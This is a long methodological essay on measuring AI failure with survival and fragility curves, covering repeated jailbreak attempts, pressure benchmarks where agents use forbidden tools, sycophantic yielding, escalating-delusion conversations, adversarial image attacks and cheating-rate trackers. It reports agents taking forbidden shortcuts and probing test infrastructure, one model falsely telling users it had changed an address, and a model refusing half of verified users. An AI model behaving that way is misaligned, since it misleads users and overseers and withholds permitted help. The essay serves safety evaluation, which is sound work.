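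The main tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of prompts that have not yet failed by multiplying the survival rates of each attempt so far. Here every prompt either failed or reached the tenth attempt, so the curve equals 1 − ASR@N, where ASR@N is the share of prompts that failed within N attempts. After ten attempts, 48 percent of prompts had survived on Phi-3 Mini, 90 percent on Llama 3.2 3B and 93 percent on Qwen3 4B. Chance could explain the difference between Llama and Qwen, but the difference between Phi-3 Mini and the other two models is far too large for that.

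Topol also calculates the per-attempt failure rate, which is the chance that a model that has survived so far will fail on the next attempt. He reads a falling rate as "infant mortality", meaning that a model that survives the first attacks will probably resist later ones, and a rising rate as "wear-out" under sustained attack. On Phi-3 Mini, the rate fell from an average of about 11 percent over the first five attempts to about 3 percent over the next five, as calculated from the published survival figures. Topol describes the first six attempts as a critical window in which the model's guardrails weaken, and suggests closer monitoring or resetting the conversation during that window.

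The experiment can't support that reading because Topol reset the conversation before every attempt. A model that starts a new conversation has no record of earlier attempts, so they can't make it more or less likely to fail. The rate falls because the prompts that most easily cause failures do so first, which leaves the harder ones.

Suppose half of the prompts fail 50 percent of the time and the other half 2 percent of the time. The failure rate is 26 percent on the first attempt. Among the prompts that survive, it is 18 percent on the second attempt, 5 percent on the fifth and 2 percent on the tenth, although no prompt's own rate has changed. With a Beta distribution, the failure rate on the attempt after N survivals is

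α / (α + b + N),

which also falls with every attempt. Topol's results show that the prompts do differ. On Phi-3 Mini, 80 percent of the misinformation prompts failed within ten attempts, compared with 25 percent of those about illegal activities.

For the same reason, identical and independent attempts can't produce a truly rising rate. An apparent rise must come from chance or from something that changed during the test, such as an update to the model or the judge. Chance is likely here, since only six prompts failed on Llama and four on Qwen. Topol's advice against using models with a rising rate in long-running assistants therefore needs evidence from a test that keeps earlier attempts in the conversation.

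The reported median times to failure are also misleading. The median is the first attempt by which at least half of the prompts have failed. At least 90 percent of prompts survived all ten attempts on Llama and Qwen, so any median must be above ten. Topol's table gives 2 for Llama and 6 for Qwen. These appear to be medians among only the prompts that failed, which leaves out the censored observations. The table also gives 2 for Phi-3 Mini, but 57 percent of prompts survived five attempts and 48 percent survived ten, so the median must be between 6 and 10. The published medians make Llama and Phi-3 Mini look equally easy to break, even though five times as many prompts failed on Phi-3 Mini.

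Biroli's results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much such an omission can matter. He could estimate failure rates separately for only 80 of 100 prompts, mostly because the others produced too few failures. Those 80 prompts imply a typical failure rate of about 13 percent per attempt. A fit to all 100, which treats prompts that never failed as censored observations, gives about 6 percent.

When the median doesn't exist, an evaluator can report the restricted mean survival time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for agents that may end a task early, and defines it as the area under the survival curve up to a fixed limit. For jailbreaks, it is the average number of attempts used per prompt, with prompts that never succeed counted at the limit. Topol's survival figures give between 9.2 and 9.6 attempts for Llama and between 5.8 and 7.9 for Phi-3 Mini, with a limit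 of ten. The limit has to be the same for every model, because a higher limit can raise the average but can't lower it.

### Attempts that do build on one another

The per-attempt failure rate is more informative when later attempts differ from earlier ones. In a continuing conversation, every message adds to what the model reads, so its behavior can change. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) fits survival models to conversations, using measurements that vary from turn to turn, such as how abruptly the conversation drifts. One survival model assumes that these measurements stretch or compress the time to failure. Its lognormal form has the same formula as a fragility curve, with the number of turns as the intensity and a median (θ) that depends on the conversation.

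Even then, prompts that differ in difficulty can produce a falling rate. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) deals with this in a test that tries a series of attack strategies on AI agents in several languages. For harmful intent i at strategy s, its model of the failure rate is

hᵢ(s) · exp(c · x),

where x indicates the language and c is its effect. Each intent has its own baseline, hᵢ(s), so the model compares languages only within the same intent. A language can't look dangerous merely because testers used it for easier requests.

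To test whether a model changes during a conversation, an evaluator can run the whole ten-message sequence many times for each prompt, also send the tenth message at the start of a new conversation, and compare the two failure rates. If they are the same, the earlier messages had no effect. The Beta-binomial law assumes this independence, and Kazdan and colleagues say that it does not cover attackers who adapt each prompt to the previous answer. A forecast of ASR@1000 from independent attempts may therefore be far too low for an attacker who learns from the first 100.

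## Misbehavior under pressure and changed conditions

Even without an attacker, an agent may break a rule to meet a deadline, or a chatbot may play along with a user who is losing touch with reality. Evaluators who test for such failures usually have to define and number the levels of pressure or unfamiliarity themselves. The shape of the curve is meaningful only if each level increases the same kind of stress. If the levels differ in kind, a sudden jump in the curve may only reflect a change in the test.

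### Twelve levels of pressure

PropensityBench, an agent benchmark by Sehwag and colleagues, uses six types of pressure, including lack of time, financial loss and threats to the agent's own survival. Each type has five components, which together make up the pressure level. Each component has a scale from 0 (no pressure) to 10 (catastrophe), of which the tests use 1 to 9. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, while the expected loss from a delay grows from under 5 percent to over 95 percent. A fixed table sets the intensity of each component for each of the twelve messages. The senders also rise in rank, from automated notification systems to executives and board members.

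The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (AI systems copying themselves or gathering resources without permission). Combining each scenario with each type of pressure gives 5,874 tests, which the researchers ran on 12 models. On average, the agents used the harmful tool in 18.6 percent of tests without pressure and in 46.9 percent by the end of the twelfth level.

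The published curves show the share of each model's failures that had occurred by each level. Multiplying those shares by the model's total failure rate gives the approximate share of all tests it had failed by each level, shown here for five models.

| Model | No pressure | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Level 12 | Average level at failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 7% | 11% | 12% | 12% | 1.8 |
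| GPT-4o | 5% | 14% | 22% | 36% | 46% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 31% | 71% | 77% | 78% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12% | 28% | 46% | 52% | 55% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 58% | 77% | 78% | 79% | 1.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash look about equally safe without pressure, but at full pressure their failure rates are 12, 46 and 78 percent, respectively.

The average in the last column can mislead because it covers only the tests in which the model failed. For Claude Sonnet 4, it leaves out the 88 percent of tests in which the model never used the harmful tool, which are censored observations. Sehwag and colleagues conclude from the timing of failures that GPT-4o is more resilient than Claude Sonnet 4, whose safety training they say breaks at low pressure. But at every pressure level, Claude Sonnet 4 had failed on a smaller share of tests than GPT-4o.

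GPT-4o's failure rate rises nearly linearly, by about 3 percentage points per level from level 1 to level 12, with no threshold below which the model is safe. The level numbers show only the order of the levels, not the distance between them, so a different numbering would make the line curve, but it would not create a safe range.

The messages differ mostly in degree, but the number of failed attempts grows with the pressure. The agent gets up to 12 turns at each level, so by the last message it may have spent 144 turns with a safe tool that returns only errors. A control run with twelve neutral reminders would show how much of the rise in misbehavior comes from repetition.

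For some models, renaming the harmful tool raises the failure rate more than all of the pressure does. Sehwag and colleagues tested the tool under its usual alarming name and under a harmless-sounding one, with the same function and the same explicit warning about its consequences. Under the alarming name, twelve levels of pressure raised o4-mini's failure rate from 7.8 to 15.8 percent. Under the harmless name, the rate rose from about 33 percent without pressure to 59.3 percent after all twelve levels. Anyone who plots failure rate against pressure therefore has to report how the test names its tools.

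### A top level with different questions

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) measures distance from familiar conditions. The study starts with 100 grade-school math problems and adds 4,473 altered versions, in seven families with five levels each. Five families reword the problem, add typing errors, change the formatting, insert irrelevant sentences or pad the text. Their levels depend on how much of the text changed, so a version intended for level 3 counts as level 2 if the change turned out smaller. A sixth family adds instructions that conflict with the task, from a mild suggestion to a supposed order from an administrator. In the seventh, the question has no answer, and the model should say so.

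Accuracy over all seven families falls gradually up to level 4 and then drops sharply at level 5. Between the unaltered problems and level 5, it falls from 98 to 65 percent for o4-mini, from 94 to 46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 89 to 41 for GPT-4o mini and from 72 to 41 for the small open model phi4-mini.

Part of this cliff comes from the seventh family, whose levels are five different kinds of unanswerable question. At level 1 the question lacks necessary information, and the models detect this 92 to 95 percent of the time. At level 5 the question rests on an impossible premise. Three of the four models detect the problem in only 7 or 8 percent of these questions and calculate an answer to the rest, while phi4-mini detects it in 47 percent. If Golsefid had numbered the kinds in the opposite order, this part of the drop would have appeared at level 1.

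The study doesn't give the number of tests at each level, but its results limit how much of the cliff can be explained by questions with impossible premises. o4-mini scored 65 percent at level 5, so these questions can make up at most about 38 percent of that level, even if it got every other test right. All four models took the same tests, so the same limit applies to GPT-4o mini, which got at most about 62 percent of the other level 5 tests right. That is well below its 89 percent on unaltered problems, so some of its decline must have another cause.

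Conflicting instructions are one such cause. Golsefid defines a model's collapse point in each family of alterations as the first level at which its accuracy falls below 80 percent of the model's accuracy on the unaltered problems. GPT-4o mini collapses at level 2 when given conflicting instructions, phi4-mini at level 4, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at level 5. The last two never collapse in the five families that change only the text around the task.

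A separate curve for each family would have shown all of this. For the unanswerable questions, five separate rates would be better than a curve, because a collapse point has no meaning when the order of the levels is arbitrary.

### Thirty days of escalating delusions

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) uses time as the axis. The researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day. The simulated user begins with stress and a question about online privacy, gradually comes to believe that algorithms control the people around him, and ends by asking the AI to be his ally. Four trained psychology students rated each reply on a scale from 1 (treats his fears as ordinary questions about technology) to 4 (consistently treats them as signs of a mental health problem).

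For each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the median rating:

m(t) = 1 + (L − 1) / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₅₀))).

Here t is the day, L is the level at which the ratings settle, k is the steepness, and t₅₀ is the day the curve is halfway between 1 and L. This curve tracks recognition of the crisis, so, unlike a fragility curve, it rises as the model's behavior improves. The table shows eight of the eleven fits. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the curve explains.

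| Model | Half-way day (95% interval) | R² | First advice to step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 (2.4–2.7) | 0.996 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.6 (3.8–6.7) | 0.960 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7.6 (2.9–8.4) | 0.859 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.8 (2.4–22.9) | 0.930 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20.9 (15.1–21.0) | 0.976 | Day 21 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 21.1 (1.5–23.0) | 0.815 | Day 22 |
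| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 (21.1–27.5) | 0.933 | Day 29 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 24.9 (2.8–27.8) | 0.069 | Never |

The half-way days range from 2.5 to 24.9, but some are almost meaningless. Claude Opus 3 kept switching between the two ways of responding, and its curve explains only 7 percent of the variation. For GPT-5.1 Thinking and Claude Haiku 3.5, the interval covers most of the month. The intervals reflect only disagreement among the four raters. The researchers ran one conversation per model, so nobody knows how much the half-way day would change if they ran the script again.

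Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Gemini 2.5 models have no half-way day because they treated the messages as ordinary questions for all 30 days. They are censored observations, and a comparison limited to the fitted models would leave out the worst results.

The subject of the messages also changes. For the first 20 days the user suspects companies, colleagues and friends. On day 21 he asks whether the AI is different from other algorithms, and soon he believes that it is sending him secret signals. Six models first interpreted the messages in clinical terms between days 21 and 26. Claude Opus 4.1 did so abruptly, on day 21. These models may have reacted to the new subject rather than to three weeks of accumulating signs. Starting a new conversation with the message from day 21 would help distinguish these explanations.

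Whether a model counts as failing here also depends on the choice of limit state. Both GPT-5.1 models eventually recognized the crisis consistently, but neither ever advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. If failure means not having given that advice, 12 of the 15 models were still failing at the end of the first week and 7 at the end of the month.

Recognizing psychosis earlier isn't always better. Sterna and colleagues criticize Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating the user as ill by day 3, when he had mentioned only stress, poor sleep, oddly well-targeted ads and a worry about being watched. Every conversation in the study is with a user who does become psychotic, so the results can't show how often a model would treat a merely worried person as ill. Testing models on a second script in which the worries stay ordinary would measure this.

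### A cliff, a change of direction and a reversal

Some curves do have a real cliff. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, tried to make four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters write shorter or longer answers by steering them, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations while it writes. The axis is the strength of that addition, so its levels differ only in degree. Steering toward shorter answers reduced length by at most 12 to 30 percent, depending on the model. Beyond that, the models abruptly began returning empty text. An empty answer isn't misbehavior, but it shows that a small increase in intensity can push a model from normal operation into complete failure.

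The edge differs greatly between models, at a strength of about 4 for Mistral and about 200 for Gemma. Much of this gap arises because Gemma's activations are about 40 times as large. Divided by the typical size of each model's activations, the limits range only from about 0.15 for Qwen to 0.64 for Llama. The curve may also be less flat before the edge than it looks, because Bhandari and Wade used only about ten prompts per strength in each of five runs. Zero failures in 50 prompts is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 percent.

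In other studies, the direction of the curve depends on the conditions. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents and varied how many were instructed to behave safely and ethically. More such agents lowered an index of harmful group dynamics by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. Across 16 languages, the instructions helped in eight and had no effect or did harm in the other eight. A curve that pooled the languages would hide both effects. When Fukui repeated the experiment with three model families, the benefit in English appeared in all three, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model.

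Stronger pressure can make a model less likely to give in. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models would change their answers when a user disagreed. Four people rated how forceful each user statement was. For plain disagreement, the ratings ran from 2.25 for "I disagree with that" to 6.00 for "That answer is simply unacceptable", and the most forceful claims of expertise and appeals to a textbook reached 6.50. In one part of the study, each conversation contained a single statement, which separated the force of the wording from the number of attempts. PropensityBench mixes the two.

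For both GPT-6 models in the study, each additional point of force roughly halved the odds that the model would give in. Only Ministral 14B clearly gave in more often to stronger wording. An evaluator who tested the GPT-6 models with only the most forceful statements, assuming those were the worst case, would have underestimated how often the models give in.

### The opposite error

A model that never changes its answer has a flat failure curve, but users can't correct its mistakes. Similarly, a model can lower its jailbreak rate by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. A failure curve alone can't distinguish such a model from one that recognizes which requests to refuse.

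To measure both errors, Basta and colleagues first found questions that each model consistently answered correctly and others that it consistently answered incorrectly. The simulated user then used the same wording to push for a wrong answer on the first set and the right answer on the second. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often the model gives in when the user is wrong, and the hit rate, H, is how often it gives in when the user is right.

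Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, converts the two rates into sensitivity, d′, and bias, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

The function z is the inverse of Φ, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how much more readily the model gives in to a user who is right than to one who is wrong. Bias, c, measures how reluctant the model is to give in to anyone, and is positive if it tends to hold out and negative if it tends to yield.

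The table shows the results when users claimed to be experts. In two rows, the model had an extra instruction to change its answer only if a second check or a sound argument supported the change.

| Model | Gives in when user is wrong (F) | Gives in when user is right (H) | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.7% | 60.8% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna, with instruction | 0.7% | 31.9% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
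| Ministral 3B | 62.0% | 87.6% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 92.0% | 0.48 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 98.6% | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with instruction | 10.7% | 38.0% | 0.93 | 0.77 |

With the instruction, GPT-6 Luna yielded to wrong users about a tenth as often, but it also accepted only about half as many valid corrections. For every 100 questions of each kind, the instruction prevented 6 mistakes and blocked 29 valid corrections. The model's sensitivity hardly changed, so it had become less likely to change its answers but little better at telling valid corrections from wrong ones.

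Llama did become more sensitive, but part of the gain may be a measurement artifact, because both of its original rates were too close to 100 percent to estimate d′ reliably. With the instruction, Llama yielded to wrong users 10.7 percent of the time, close to GPT-6 Luna's 6.7 percent without it, but accepted far fewer valid corrections than Luna did.

The questions that a model gets right are probably easier than the ones it gets wrong, so these sensitivity estimates (d′) partly reflect that difference in difficulty. The formula also assumes that the model's conviction varies equally in both sets, an assumption that Basta and colleagues did not test.

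Sensitivity and bias also have a simple relation to fragility curves. Suppose that the model gives in to wrong users along a lognormal curve with median θ_W and to right users along one with median θ_R, and that both curves have dispersion β. Since z undoes Φ, at intensity x

d′ = ln(θ_W / θ_R) / β

c = ln( √(θ_W · θ_R) / x ) / β.

Sensitivity is then the same at every intensity and depends only on how far apart the two curves are and how steep they are. Bias falls as the pressure grows.

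As an invented example, suppose θ_W is 8, θ_R is 2 and β is 0.8. At an intensity of 4, the model gives in to 19 percent of wrong users and 81 percent of right ones. If further training multiplies both medians by four, the rates fall to 0.5 and 19 percent. The training looks very successful on the failure curve alone, but d′ stays at 1.73. If training had multiplied only θ_W by four, d′ would have doubled to 3.47.

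Measuring both kinds of error is just as important when a model takes actions. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents who could change an email address only for verified users. Ministral 8B made the change without valid verification in 1.3 percent of 960 conversations, and Ministral 3B in 8.0 percent. The 8B model was about six times as safe by that measure, but it also refused 50 percent of verified users, compared with 3 percent for the 3B model, and falsely told another 20 percent that it had changed the address. The other five models never made an unauthorized change and almost never refused a verified user, although some of them had readily abandoned correct answers in the first experiment. All of the conversations come from 30 scenarios with the same template, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of request.

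An evaluator who tests jailbreaks can draw the second curve by applying the same attacks, at the same strengths, to harmless requests. If a model refuses anything with unusual wording, it will refuse more harmless requests as attack strength increases.

PropensityBench would need a different control. GPT-4o, whose failures came latest, also abandoned the task most often, at 52 percent of the pressure levels. Sehwag and colleagues count this as good behavior, which is reasonable when the safe tool never works. But real software often starts working after a few errors, and an agent that gave up at once would then be too cautious. Running the same twelve levels with such a tool would show how often pressure makes an agent abandon a task it could have finished safely.

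## Comparing models by one rate, by a curve or by a summary number

A buyer choosing between two models, or a regulator setting a limit, would usually prefer a single number for each model. If the models' fragility curves never cross, a failure rate at one attack strength is enough to rank them. If the curves cross, the model that is safer against weak attacks is more dangerous against strong ones, so the ranking depends on which strength the evaluator tested.

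### Where two curves cross

Two lognormal curves with the same dispersion (β) and different medians never cross. If the dispersions differ, the curves cross exactly once, at the intensity x* given by

ln x* = (β_B ln θ_A − β_A ln θ_B) / (β_B − β_A).

Suppose model A has a median (θ) of 4 and a dispersion of 0.4, and model B has a median of 6 and a dispersion of 1. Their curves cross at a strength of about 3.1, where both models fail 25 percent of the time.

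| Attack strength | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% |
| 4 | 50% | 34% |
| 8 | 96% | 61% |

An evaluator who tests at strength 2 will recommend A, and one who tests at strength 4 will recommend B, even though neither has made a measurement error.

Nearly every pair of fitted curves crosses, because estimated dispersions are almost never identical, but the crossing is often irrelevant. For example, if B's dispersion were 0.5, the curves would cross at a strength of 0.8, where both models would fail about once in 40,000 trials. B would be the safer model at almost any strength worth testing.

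In PropensityBench, the curves for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B cross, and this crossing does matter. Without pressure, Gemini used the harmful tool less often than Llama, but it used it slightly more often at the first level of pressure and far more often by the twelfth. Curves for attack methods can cross too, as those for the suffix writer and the random letter changes did within 15 attempts on GPT-4.1-mini.

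### Rankings of image classifiers

The most systematic evidence on crossings comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 classifiers trained to resist attack. Twenty classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, and ten classify larger ones from ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images, the researchers looked for the smallest change that makes the classifier err, which is the image's capacity. They plot the share of images still classified correctly at each size of change, whereas a fragility curve plots the share misclassified.

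Leaderboards usually rank defenses at one standard size of change to the image. Scionis and colleagues recalculated the ranking at ten sizes. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defenses moved at least five places when size was measured by the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes). On ImageNet, all ten defenses moved at least two places when size was measured by the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any pixel value).

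Changes in rank somewhat exaggerate the instability. At the standard ℓ2 size, seven CIFAR-10 defenses lie within 5 percentage points of one another, and each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a small difference can move a defense several places. Only one pair of ℓ∞ curves in the paper crosses beyond the standard size, so most of the movement on ImageNet must occur at smaller sizes or among nearly tied defenses.

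To rank defenses without choosing a size, the paper proposes the Defense Optimality Index:

DOI = area under the defense's curve / area under the frontier's curve.

The frontier is an imaginary classifier that resists attacks on each image as well as the best real defense in the pool. The area under such a curve equals the average capacity, counting capacity as zero for images the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The index is therefore a defense's average capacity divided by the frontier's. The table compares the two rankings for six CIFAR-10 defenses under the ℓ2 norm.

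| Defense | Correct at the standard size | Place | Index | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0 | 1 |
| C13 | 73.3% | 3 | 74.2 | 2 |
| C8 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9 | 3 |
| C9 | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4 | 7 |
| C19 | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5 | 8 |
| C4 | 70.1% | 6 | 58.3 | 9 |

Some of these shifts are far too large to be chance. C8 rises from 14th to 3rd because it holds up well against larger changes. C19 beats C9 by 11 points at the standard size, but their curves cross at a larger size, and C9 scores slightly better on the index.

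A reader who saw only the index would think C9 and C19 were about equally good at everything. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area doesn't show whether a defense is stronger against small changes or large ones, and advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters for their use. The ranking also depends on how the size of a change is measured. C6 ranks first under the ℓ∞ norm and 16th under ℓ2. Adding a better defense to the pool lowers the other defenses' indexes without changing their order, because all of them are divided by the same area. Adding a better attack can change the order. The pool contains only attacks that use the classifier's gradients, so a defense that hides its gradients may look stronger than it is.

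A rate at one level of attacker effort can mislead in the same way. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the size of the change fixed and raised the number of search steps from 10 to 200. One image model's survival rate fell from 60.1 to 8.4 percent, while another's fell by only 2 percentage points. Across 42 models, the survival rate after 10 steps had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the drop between 10 and 200 steps, so the 10-step rate did not predict which models would lose the most.

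### When one rate is enough

A curve adds little in three common cases. In the first, one model is safer at every intensity that matters. For example, C9 is less robust than C6 at every size of change under the ℓ∞ norm, so a test at any size would rank them correctly. An evaluator can check for this by testing only the weakest and strongest relevant intensities. Two lognormal curves cross at most once, so a model that fails less often at both intensities also fails less often everywhere in between. The check assumes that the curves are lognormal, and both differences must be larger than the sampling error.

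A decision may also concern only one intensity. If a service locks an account after ten refused requests, the share of requests that succeed within ten attempts (ASR@10) is close to the quantity its operator needs. As long as a company's agent always works with the same instructions and tools, the company doesn't need to know how the agent would behave with different ones.

Finally, an evaluator may only want to show that a failure exists. One reproducible jailbreak is enough to refute a claim that nobody can get past a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute did not need a curve to show that its testers could break every system they tried.

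### What a curve would add to a cheating rate

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives each of 20 models a single cheating rate. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent took a forbidden shortcut, averaged over 25 scenarios. It is 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the highest rate is 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

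A single rate is enough to show that a model that cheats in 62.8 percent of runs is a worse choice for this kind of work than one that cheats in 0.8 percent. Single rates are less helpful for comparing the better models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1 percent. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, and so would a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first has a specific fault that its developer might fix, while the second could cheat in any scenario.

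One possible axis is how strictly the instructions forbid cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. One didn't mention cheating, one asked the model to solve the task legitimately, and one listed prohibited behaviors and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent as the prompts became stricter, but it rose for four models. With 23 runs per model and prompt, one run changes a model's rate by 4.3 percentage points, so a small rise could be chance. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure, a change an overall rate wouldn't show.

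Clarifying an instruction slightly can change the failure rate a lot. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being tested on its own ability to play chess, and the model used a chess engine in all 20 runs. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five runs. With so few runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 45 percent, but the drop from 100 percent is clear. A rate measured with the vague instruction may partly reflect how the model interprets that instruction.

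For Gray Swan, a curve with six levels of strictness would require six versions of each of its 25 scenarios, or 150 in total, with only the strictness of the rules changing between versions of a scenario. Running each version five times on 20 models would take 15,000 runs, compared with 2,500 for one level. At the strictest level, the best models would probably cheat too rarely for five runs per scenario to tell them apart. The money would be better spent on vaguer rules or harder tasks, where the best models fail often enough to be compared.

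The tracker's jailbreak tests would take less work to extend, because each new attempt adds to those already made. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, it is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds against Astra could be anywhere from 1.4 percent, if the same few requests always succeed, to 13 percent, if all requests are equally likely to succeed. For Neon, the range is 5.7 to 44 percent. These ranges overlap, so the published rates don't show which model is safer against an attacker who tries ten times.

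### Objections to curves

A curve doesn't always need more trials than a single rate. The invented test in the section on fitting had 100 trials at each of the strengths 1, 2 and 4, with 2, 16 and 50 failures respectively. The fitted curve has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points at strength 2. If the evaluator had run all 300 trials at that strength, the standard error would have been 2.1 points. Provided the lognormal formula fits, she loses a little precision at strength 2 by testing all three strengths, but she also learns about the others.

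Deeper attacks take more compute. In tests by Huang and colleagues, 10 search steps took 2.15 GPU-hours and 200 steps took 41, so they looked for a quick way to identify models that need the longer test. They measured how much more a 10-step attack reduces the classifier's lead for the correct answer than a one-step attack does. The 11 models that scored highest on this measure were all among the 17 that later lost at least 20 points. Selecting 11 models by survival rate found only 5 of the 17.

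An evaluator can also stop testing a new model early if it is clearly worse. Scionis and colleagues rejected C9 after 4,000 queries per image because its curve was already below C6's curve after 12,000. More searching can only find smaller successful changes, so C9's curve could not have risen. The same reasoning applies to language models when further attempts or attack methods can only add to the requests on which an attack has succeeded. Random judge errors weaken this reasoning, since more attempts also produce more false alarms.

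If few readers can interpret a curve, a report can lead with one rate at a named intensity and print the curve below it. Single numbers are also easy to misread, partly because authors leave out so much information. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

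A more serious worry is that developers will choose a flattering range of attack strengths. The developer of model A could stop testing at strength 3, and the developer of model B could start at 4. But a developer who publishes only one rate has even more freedom, since she can choose the most favorable strength, and readers can't see the failure rates on either side of it. An outside evaluator can remove most of this freedom by setting the range before testing, using it for every model and always including the unattacked prompts.

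A curve can also join points that measure different quantities. Ulurmak and Kurban avoid comparing numbers from different papers when the test procedures change the estimand, and they want evaluators to fix attempt budgets in advance. By that standard, the success rates for one attempt, ten independent attempts and a ten-turn conversation are three different quantities. Plotting them from left to right would produce a rising line, but it wouldn't show the effect of increasing any single variable.

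Figures from Gray Swan's public competitions show how far apart such rates can be. Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, and participants broke a model in 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26 percent) broke a model at least once. Both rates describe the same contests, but they belong on different curves. The objection is sound, and the remedy is to draw a separate curve for each kind of attempt.

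### Four summary numbers

Even when an evaluator has measured a whole curve for each model, someone will want to rank the models. The ranking can depend on the choice of summary, as it does for the invented models A and B. Higher values are better throughout.

| Summary number | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.0 | 6.0 | B |
| Intensity with 5 percent failures | 2.1 | 1.2 | A |
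| Intensity with 1 percent failures | 1.6 | 0.6 | A |
| Area above the failure curve, up to 4 | 3.49 | 3.42 | A |
| Area above the failure curve, up to 8 | 4.3 | 5.5 | B |
| Area above the failure curve, no limit | 4.3 | 9.9 | B |

The median is the easiest summary number to estimate, because tests near it produce plenty of both failures and passes, and it depends little on the assumed formula. Compute to 50 percent risk is a similar measure. But few operators would accept a system that fails half the time, so the median describes conditions that most of them hope to avoid.

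A low-percentile intensity is more useful because it shows how strong an attack can be before failures become more than occasional. It equals θ · exp(−1.645β) for 5 percent and θ · exp(−2.326β) for 1 percent. The evaluator should choose a percentile that her tests reached. In the test with 2, 16 and 50 failures, the failure rate reaches 5 percent at a strength of 1.30 on the lognormal curve and 1.28 on the logistic one. For a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the curves give strengths of 0.48 and 0.28 respectively, and the test included no trials at either strength.

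The area uses the whole curve, but its value depends on where testing stopped. A scores slightly better than B if testing ends at strength 4, but B scores much better if it ends at 8. With no upper limit on strength, the area equals the average capacity, which for a lognormal curve is θ · exp(β²/2), so it increases with the dispersion β. At a median of 1, raising the dispersion from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the area from 1.02 to 1.38, although the system with the larger dispersion fails far more often under weak loads.

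Nuclear engineers prefer a deliberately cautious number, the high-confidence, low-probability-of-failure capacity (HCLPF). It is the intensity at which they are 95 percent confident that a component's probability of failure is no more than 5 percent:

HCLPF = θ · exp( −1.645 · (β_R + β_U) ).

Here β_R is the dispersion from randomness and β_U the dispersion from incomplete knowledge, which Kennedy and colleagues wanted to keep separate. Suppose a pump has an estimated median of 0.9 g, with β_R = 0.25 and β_U = 0.35. The engineers first allow for having overestimated the median, which lowers it to 0.9 · exp(−1.645 · 0.35), or 0.51 g. On the curve with this lower median, they then find the point where 5 percent fail. This is the HCLPF, 0.51 · exp(−1.645 · 0.25), or 0.34 g. If further study reduces β_U to 0.15, the HCLPF rises to 0.47 g, although the pump hasn't changed.

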